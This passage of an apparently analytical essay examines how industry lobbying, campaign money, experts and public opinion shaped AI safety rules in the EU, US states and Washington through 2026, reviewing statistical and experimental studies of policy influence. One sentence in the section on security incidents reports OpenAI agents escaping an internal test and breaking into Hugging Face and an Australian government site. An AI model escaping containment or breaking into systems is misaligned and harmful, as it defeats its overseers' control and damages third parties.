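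Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". The next draft removed the performance indicators and made assessing the risk of discrimination optional. The timing is consistent with company influence, but equally consistent with experts deciding that some of their first ideas were impractical.

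The campaign groups also complained of conflicts of interest in the Code's preparation. When the Commission failed to respond, they took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

Most leading developers signed the final Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Companies had reason to sign even if they disliked parts of the Code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The signatures show that most of the industry could tolerate the final text, but Meta's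 refusal suggests that the companies had not simply written it for themselves.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That November the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026.

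| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models already sold before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

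The companies thus got a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that they got none for general-purpose models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the official reason for the delay, which is that technical standards were late and some member states had not set up their enforcement authorities. This is a real problem, because a company can't easily follow a rule whose details haven't been worked out. It also explains fairly well why the rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. The Code for those models was ready and the duties had already begun, so it would have been hard to argue that developers needed more time to learn what the law required. The finished expert text seems to have protected these rules from delay, an influence the experts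 may not have expected.

Interests could also explain the difference. The high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the rules for the most powerful models mainly affect a few American companies, so European politicians had more to gain by helping the European businesses.

The Omnibus also made some smaller changes affecting general-purpose AI. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU by formally approving it. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers can still rely on an adequate code. The AI Office also gained wider authority over applications that a company builds on models from its own corporate group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. According to Stieffatre's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, member states wanted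 tighter limits on how the office uses its powers in exchange for a firmer legal basis for its investigations.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers if these aren't enough. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the start of enforcement in August as, in one important respect, a continuation of these talks. The approach is sensible for a new and technical law, but it also lets developers argue in private about what compliance requires, with the low public attention that Culpepper thinks favours business.

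The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These companies had neither published the required summaries nor joined the informal talks, so staying out of the talks seems to have made a formal request more likely. The office sent questions about safety to a separate group, which included developers of some of the most advanced models.

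These requests are an early step, and fines would come much later, if at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in effect since 10 August, that governs how the Commission can get access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it and run proceedings that may end in a fine. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that these businesses can report a provider they suspect of breaking the rules. This gives smaller companies a way to use the law against larger ones.

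The office's small staff will limit this work. AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* that supervising the most powerful models would take more than 150 people, over four times the current number. Recruitment is slow, partly because AI companies pay more than EU salary scales allow. The shortage benefits developers as much as a weaker rule would, even if nobody lobbied for it.

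The office must therefore choose what to investigate, and groups are already trying to influence that choice. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in the same article against devoting all resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because they attract press coverage. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, sees a risk that the Trump administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. If the Commission enforces the rules leniently against American developers to avoid a trade dispute, the AI Act's text will not change, so a study that compares legal texts with lobbying papers will not detect this leniency.

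## Campaign money and public pressure in Washington

Two political networks spent about $117 million on the 2026 American elections to shape AI policy. Leading the Future wants one light federal law to replace state rules. Public First wants stricter rules and wants states to keep their own. By early December, Congress had not passed the law either network wanted. Both have found it much easier to stop bills than to pass them, which matters when judging the industry's power.

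### How companies pay for influence

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which bills and subjects they discussed. They don't have to report what they asked for. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). (A watchdog group put the combined total at $7.5 million, but the three filings add up to only $5.79 million.)

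Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in all three quarters. In the first, it spent $1.6 million to OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second, it spent $1.97 million to OpenAI's $1.2 million. Both still spend much less than the older technology companies. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter and that Alphabet, Google's parent, paid 111 lobbyists.

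Anthropic has supported binding safety rules in several states, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, can't be quite right in saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The totals also cover much besides safety. Anthropic's latest filing lists child protection, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, points out in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that companies are lobbying for government support as well as against regulation.

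A super PAC has to name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a nonprofit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code does not. If the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC has to list only the nonprofit as the donor.

Leading the Future, a super PAC, had raised about $126 million by late October. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of its two founders, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

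Public First does most of its fundraising through a nonprofit, Public First Action. Scripps News reports that it has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave on condition that its money not be spent on elections. The donation may still help fund election spending indirectly. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff and issue advertising, more of the other donors' money is free for candidates. Outsiders can't check how the money is divided because the nonprofit doesn't have to name those donors.

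| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A light national law that overrides state AI rules | Stricter rules, with states free to add their own |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
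| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Very little of this advertising told voters what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both, and neither mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs did the same. Leading the Future had copied the method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A candidate who wins this way may be grateful to the donors, but the win is not evidence of whether voters agree with the donors.

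### What the win rates leave out

The results in the table come from a Bloomberg tally that NDTV Profit republished a few days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. By that count, Leading the Future won 85 percent of the time and Public First won 59 percent.

A group's win rate is a nearly useless measure of its influence. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, and its money raises that to 96 percent. Its expected number of winners rises from 38 to 38.4. Another group backs 10 candidates who each have a 40 percent chance, and its money raises that to 50 percent. Its expected number of winners rises from four to five. The second group changed more results, even though the first has a much higher win rate.

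Leading the Future looks a lot like the first group. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, but only 31 percent of that went to competitive races, according to HR NEWS, a newsletter that draws on Sledge's analysis of federal records. Much of the money for competitive races supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The network put more than $4.1 million into her campaign in total, but she lost even though the state is heavily Republican.

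Money can still matter in a safe seat, because the real contest there is the party primary. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. In Montana, Al Olszewski, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), lost a Republican primary by 30 points after Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. But the margin was so large that he might have lost anyway. The group also backed several primary candidates who already had Trump's endorsement or led the field, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes. As with its general-election record, it is therefore hard to tell how much its spending affected the results.

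A group may deliberately back sure winners so that they will listen to it later, but this doesn't always work. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat, now calls for federal guardrails.

### The race against Alex Bores

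Leading the Future opposed only one candidate in the primaries, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the group named him its first target in November 2025, while the bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. Its advertisements mostly left AI out and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that helps the immigration authorities with deportations. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future.

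Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 39 percent to 35 with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future had spent just over $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him by Bloomberg's later count, or about $13 million by Transformer's. Other pro-safety groups brought the total on his side to more than $19 million.

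Outside spending on the two sides was about equal. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put at least $10 million behind Lasher, in addition to the $8 million on Lasher's side, against $19 million on the other. Lasher had been Hochul's policy director and had her support, as well as that of the retiring congressman. He was the favourite before any AI money arrived.

Betting odds suggest that Bores gained ground after Leading the Future attacked him. On Kalshi, a prediction market, his chance of winning rose from 10 percent in November to 31 percent the day before the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61 to 68 percent, as the other candidates' chances fell. These prices don't show how much the attacks, the money spent supporting Bores, and the favourable press he got for being attacked each affected his chances. Bores lost by four points, which is close enough that the advertisements could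 have changed the result, but nobody has shown that they did.

The attack was also meant as a warning to other politicians. Fairshake had spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, in 2024, and many in Congress remembered it. The campaign against Bores seems to have worked badly as a warning. In July, the month after the primary, Illinois's governor signed his state's audit law, and on 23 July members of both parties introduced a federal bill with similar duties. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November.

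Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take cues from either AI company.

### Repeated attempts at preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws is a better test of industry power than any single election, because Leading the Future's backers have consistently wanted it and have had the president's support. Republicans first attempted it in 2025 with a clause in their main budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the clause.

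The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the senator who had promoted the clause, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the industry's allies failed even though they didn't need any Democratic votes, since Senate rules let budget bills pass with a simple majority and Republicans held 53 seats.

Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption that autumn. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over "onerous and excessive" AI rules, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*. The order can't repeal state laws, though, and a later president can cancel it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December as well.

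In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that combined preemption with more popular aims. It asked legislators to protect children, keep electricity costs down and respect intellectual property, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress has not adopted the framework.

The most moderate version appeared on 4 June in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed it, the act would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but not state laws on how people use them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become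 federal matters. The draft also included federal safety duties, but the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, still opposed it. So did Brad Carson, a founder of Public First, who called restricting the states "a generational mistake" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

After the midterms, the proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws lost most of its remaining chance of passing. Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and National Law Review now considers preemption far less likely.

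This record is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry's spending buys the policies it wants. Defenders of the demand-side theory can correctly reply that unions, state officials and Anthropic were organised on the other side. The record is also a problem for supporters of the conditional view, who would expect business to do well on issues that get little public attention. AI was getting fairly little in July 2025, long before the year's security incidents. The split between developers may explain the failure, but so may the reluctance of senators from both parties to take power away from their own states.

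### Security incidents and public alarm

Most Americans favoured AI regulation before the events of summer 2026 gave them more reason to think about it. In a Pew survey reported that February, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

In June the government used export controls to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, and another OpenAI incident involved an Australian government website. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the break-ins. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the period as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

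In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. On election day, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

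The last figure is the most interesting because it concerns what people voted on, not only what they thought, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The question combined AI with data centres, which many voters blame for high electricity bills, and people usually rate an issue as more important when a pollster names it. HR NEWS notes that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The same election produced more than 40 local votes to restrict data centres, and someone who voted for a restriction may have no view about audits of frontier models.

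Public concern seems to have influenced politicians anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than they fear industry spending. Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats suggests that its own strategists saw the same danger. (They may also have been saving money for 2028.)

Public alarm did less to shape the contents of federal bills. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft, which included audits and incident reports, about seven weeks before news of the Hugging Face break-in. The incident drew attention to a proposal that already existed, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

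### The White House accord

On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives and produced a one-page agreement on AI safety. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Brockman, who had helped fund the launch of Leading the Future, signed for OpenAI.

According to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the accord recommends four layers of control:

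- internal safeguards against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models
- a team inside the company that monitors those safeguards
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the team
- outside audits

All of this is advice about what companies "should" do. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify" the recommendations later.

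The endorsement of outside audits was a real change. Trump had dismissed fears of catastrophe as a hoax. His adviser David Sacks, who attended the lunch, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often favour slowing AI development. Researchers had been recommending audits since at least 2020, so the expertise view can explain where the idea came from better than it can explain why this administration accepted it that week.

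Companies also had little to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, and the Illinois law will require them to hire auditors from 2028 regardless of what they promise in Washington. Experts had proposed an idea that the companies already accepted, and it became useful to a president whose party was about to face voters worried about AI. The conditional view fits this sequence best, since public attention created the pressure and the president chose the easiest available response.

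The accord's lack of force is easier to explain by interests. Trump couldn't write a statute alone, but he could have asked Congress for one or made audits a condition of federal contracts. His administration had stopped the release of a model in June, so it didn't object in principle to using power over developers. A voluntary pact let companies take credit for accepting audits while keeping control over what an audit would cover and whether anyone outside would read it. This is very close to what Yew and Judge's weak-rules account predicts.

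Another possible reason is that Trump sincerely believes binding rules would lose America its lead over China. In Rodrik's terms that is a worldview, and companies have spent years encouraging it. Either way, the experts' arguments got audits into the document but were not enough to make them compulsory. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

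If the accord was meant to ease pressure for regulation, it has had little success so far. The Associated Press describes several regulatory bills and drafts, some bipartisan, circulating in Congress in the weeks before 4 December.

### The FRONTIER Act and its backers

The federal bill closest to the state laws is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills and introduced this one on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties under the bill depend on their size and include risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits.

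The audits differ from those in Illinois. The government would license competing verification organisations, and could revoke the licence of one whose judgements proved wrong in practice. Developers would need no licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that devised this approach and has promoted it around the country, explains that auditors would judge whether a company had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. That is much harder than judging whether it had followed its own plan. The bill lets the government suspend an AI model only when a catastrophe is imminent, but Fathom wants the government to be able to step in as soon as an auditor finds a gap.

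Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says that disclosure and third-party auditing already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. Leading the Future also backed the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, in his 2 June primary and called him one of its "proven legislative champions". This does not amount to support for his bill, which didn't exist yet. He published the June draft two days after the primary.

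The reactions to that draft suggest that both networks cared more about preemption than about the safety duties. A founder of Public First opposed the draft because it would have overridden state laws, even though it contained incident reporting. Leading the Future, which complains about regulation, funded the man who wrote it. Developers may be willing to accept a federal audit if it means they only have to follow one set of rules.

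The bill's current revision may therefore lose Republican support, because it removes much of what the industry would have got from the bargain. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

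### Blocking a law and obtaining one

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they can't pass a safety law by themselves.

| Stage | What a bill needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | A chair willing to schedule it | The chair, or rival committees that claim the subject |
| House vote | A majority, with Democrats holding at least 259 of 435 seats | Democratic leaders, or a split in the party |
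| Senate filibuster | 60 votes, with Democrats holding 56 seats | 41 senators |
| President | Trump's signature | Trump |
| Veto override | Two-thirds of each chamber | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

The Democrats therefore need at least four Republican senators to get a bill to Trump and at least eleven to override his veto. They also disagree among themselves, as some want the government's standards agency to write safety standards and others want to require AI companies to have a federal charter like a bank's. They could attach a narrow measure to a defence or spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto, but such a bill leaves little room for a complete system of audits.

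An opponent has to win at only one of these stages. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His group needs only enough of its 41 winners to hesitate at the right moment, whether or not most of them agree with it about AI. With Trump opposed to binding rules, it may not need any of them. The failure of a safety bill in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that campaign money had defeated it. The statistical research addresses whether lobbying changes legislators' votes at all.

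Getting a law passed takes a different kind of power, and money has a mixed record of achieving it. Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, the year after Fairshake's expensive 2024 campaign. But in September 2026 the industry's next major bill, the Clarity Act, failed to advance in the Senate, 49 to 50, although crypto companies had spent more than $200 million on that year's elections, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*. AI companies have sought preemption since 2025, also without success.

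Gridlock in Congress also helps AI developers less than it once did. When no state had a frontier law, a developer that blocked federal rules faced no rules. Now it still has to comply with laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Congress would have to pass a law to override them. Leading the Future will need 60 Senate votes for such a law, as safety advocates do for their own bills.

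## Statistical and experimental evidence on whose input policy follows

The fights in California, New York, Illinois, Brussels and Washington produced only a few laws, and a different governor or one well-timed leak could have changed several of them. Statistical studies cover hundreds of bills and thousands of public comments, so a single odd case matters less. But most measure how closely policy matches what a group wanted, which isn't the same as influence. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose who receives an expert's advice, but nobody seems to have run one on an expensive AI safety rule.

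### Comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, which would set out the Trump administration's AI policy. It received 10,068 submissions. An analysis by the think tank IFP, *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), found that individuals sent about 93 percent of them. About 95 percent of the individuals' submissions concerned copyright, and most were very short. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas.

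*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics each type of respondent wrote about with the topics in the plan. It used topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Individuals worried about what AI would do to people's lives, while other respondents wrote more about developing it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development.

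This is weak evidence that companies influenced the plan. Trump had ordered the plan in January, before anyone sent a letter, as part of an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. His staff could have written a plan that resembled the companies' letters without reading any of them. Companies may have influenced the order itself, but a study of the letters can't detect that.

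Grouping letters by topic also obscures disagreements. A letter in favor of compulsory security tests and a letter in favor of the government leaving security to developers both count as letters about security. If the plan had followed the number of letters on each topic, it would have been mainly about copyright, which few people would consider a sensible AI policy.

The mix of respondents also depends on how a government asks for input. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations in Australia and two other countries. In Australia, individuals sent only 36 percent of the responses, and the paper attributes differences in who responded partly to each government's outreach. It also argues that policymakers did not really listen to citizens.

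### Supplying evidence and having influence

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied who gives federal agencies evidence about AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 potential regulations, then removed form letters and comments shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and a statistical model to compare types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

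A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil-society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. These results count against the theory that companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in written comments.

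Citing more research doesn't show that universities had more influence. Suppose an agency proposes yearly safety audits. A university sends a comment citing thirty papers on why audits work. A developer cites nothing, but writes that an auditor could leak its model weights and that it would delay its next release. If the agency drops the audits because of the developer's letter, the developer had all the influence even though the university supplied nearly all the evidence. The developer could also have made its case in a meeting instead of a letter.

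Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect the citations had, since many of the proposals never became rules. They also describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no corresponding change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

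The number of lobbyists measures effort rather than influence. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and concluded that they were probably having a disproportionate influence. That may be true, but a company may hire more lobbyists because it is losing. Technology firms hired only a fifth of the lobbyists, and many of the rest worked for banks, insurers, carmakers and other businesses that may have no view on frontier safety.

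Comparing comments with the final wording of a rule comes closer to measuring influence. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies and used language models to match them with provisions. When a comment matched a provision that the agency then modified, the agency had adopted the comment's wording 11 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for provisions that the agency added. These percentages don't measure a commenter's chance of success, because they exclude comments on provisions that stayed the same. Several commenters may also have suggested the same words. And because the data cover federal rules of all kinds, from fisheries to telephones, they provide little evidence about AI safety.

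A study of the Environmental Protection Agency shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined 12,243 duties in proposed rules. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. Among duties within the same rule, however, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed duties, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. Perhaps controversial rules attract more comments and also get revised more for unrelated reasons. Most of the revisions affected duties that no commenter had addressed.

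### Which AI bills pass

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin at a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, examined why Congress had passed no AI safety law. It followed 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 and reported that 4.23 percent reached any final outcome, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills. But its chart shows three bills passed and one declined, which is 2.7 percent of the 150. None of the three that passed concerned AI safety.

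At the usual rate, about nine of the 150 bills would have reached an outcome, so the shortfall is only a few bills. That is too few to show that the AI industry blocked these bills.

Khan and colleagues also report that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall in committee. I wouldn't put much weight on this finding. Their model had twelve predictors, so one could easily look important by chance. Nearly all the bills that did not stall in committee also failed somewhere else, so the model mostly compares one kind of failure with another.

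States pass far more AI laws, but counts vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that governors signed 219 of 1,065 AI bills in 2025, or 21 percent. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) put the number of new laws at roughly 100 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*. The count depends partly on whether a budget bill that mentions AI once is treated as an AI bill, a choice that could double the pass rate.

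In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim used logistic regression on more than 600 state bills to estimate how each factor changed a bill's odds of passing. Bills with more co-sponsors were more likely to pass, the opposite of the federal result. Bills whose sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor were also more likely to pass. Co-sponsors may help a bill, but legislators also like to put their names on bills that are going to pass.

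In a larger study, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 to see which got a floor vote and which of those became law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a vote, and agreement across parties mattered most for enactment. These findings are useful to anyone drafting a bill, but they don't show whether a bill lacked support from the other party because of lobbying, expert doubts or plain partisanship.

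Party differences also depend on the type of bill. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied state laws and more than 1,700 individual votes, all predating the current frontier bills. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer-protection rules for AI, but votes on economic development showed no clear partisan pattern. States with higher unemployment and inflation adopted fewer AI laws. These are associations from 32 roll calls. Votes on frontier safety may follow a different pattern, as the unanimous Illinois House vote for audits suggests.

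*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of cost. It sorts 386 bills from 2025 into themes. By October, states had passed 38.6 percent of the bills on responsible governance, which mostly concern how government operates, and 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. A bill that makes an agency write an AI policy costs companies little, so the difference fits the pattern in the frontier laws, where cheap duties survived and expensive ones usually didn't.

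Denford and colleagues measured state conditions, such as income and the strength of local business, and then guessed at the reasons for their results. They suggest that technology companies may slow down bills in rich Democratic states, and that fewer bills fail in states with strong businesses because those businesses help write them. Both explanations could be true, but they attribute opposite outcomes to company influence. Testing them would require a record of what the companies asked for.

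### Experiments with expert information

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested whether legislators pay attention to experts on AI. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information, some received a story about AI's effects, and a control group received only background on the think tank. They then recorded who clicked on links or signed up for and attended a webinar.

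Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two increases is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 5 offices in 100 had responded to the plain email, a 28 percent increase would bring that to 6.4. Expert information can evidently win some attention, but so can anecdotes, which lobbyists have plenty of. The experiment didn't measure votes, so it can't show whether anyone's position changed.

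*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether research findings changed policy in Brazilian municipalities. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent such letters.

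Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, and those who gave up networking to hear about tax research may have been keener on tax policy anyway. The researchers therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who stayed away. They estimate that attending raised the chance of using the letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32 percent. At that attendance rate, inviting 1,000 mayors would lead roughly 39 more municipalities to use the letters.

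The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21. A second experiment makes the result more believable. 764 municipal officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Most then moved their beliefs towards its findings, though about a quarter did not change their beliefs. In Rodrik's terms, the research changed π, the probability that a policy will work.

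The experiment with mayors by Hjort and colleagues is the best experimental evidence for the expertise view, but it is also consistent with Stigler's. The mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and they learned from the research how to get it. Reminder letters are also cheap, and tax evaders have no organized lobby to oppose them. Hjort and colleagues point out that research may have less effect on policies that are expensive or politically sensitive, and an audit mandate for AI developers is both.

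Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, gave randomly chosen state legislators research on pending bills, a much closer test than emailing a link. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* reports that legislators' beliefs about what proposals would cost were inaccurate and biased, but improved when they received expert research, and that their positions then fit those beliefs better. Fiscal estimates are an easier case than AI risk, though, because a budget office can give legislators one number, while AI experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

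### Lobbying and public opinion across many issues

Research on other policies covers more cases and longer periods. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues chose 98 issues by asking a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on. They identified the sides on each issue, compared the sides' resources, and followed each issue for about four years.

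About 60 percent of the campaigns for change failed. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, as they have had in Congress's fights over AI.

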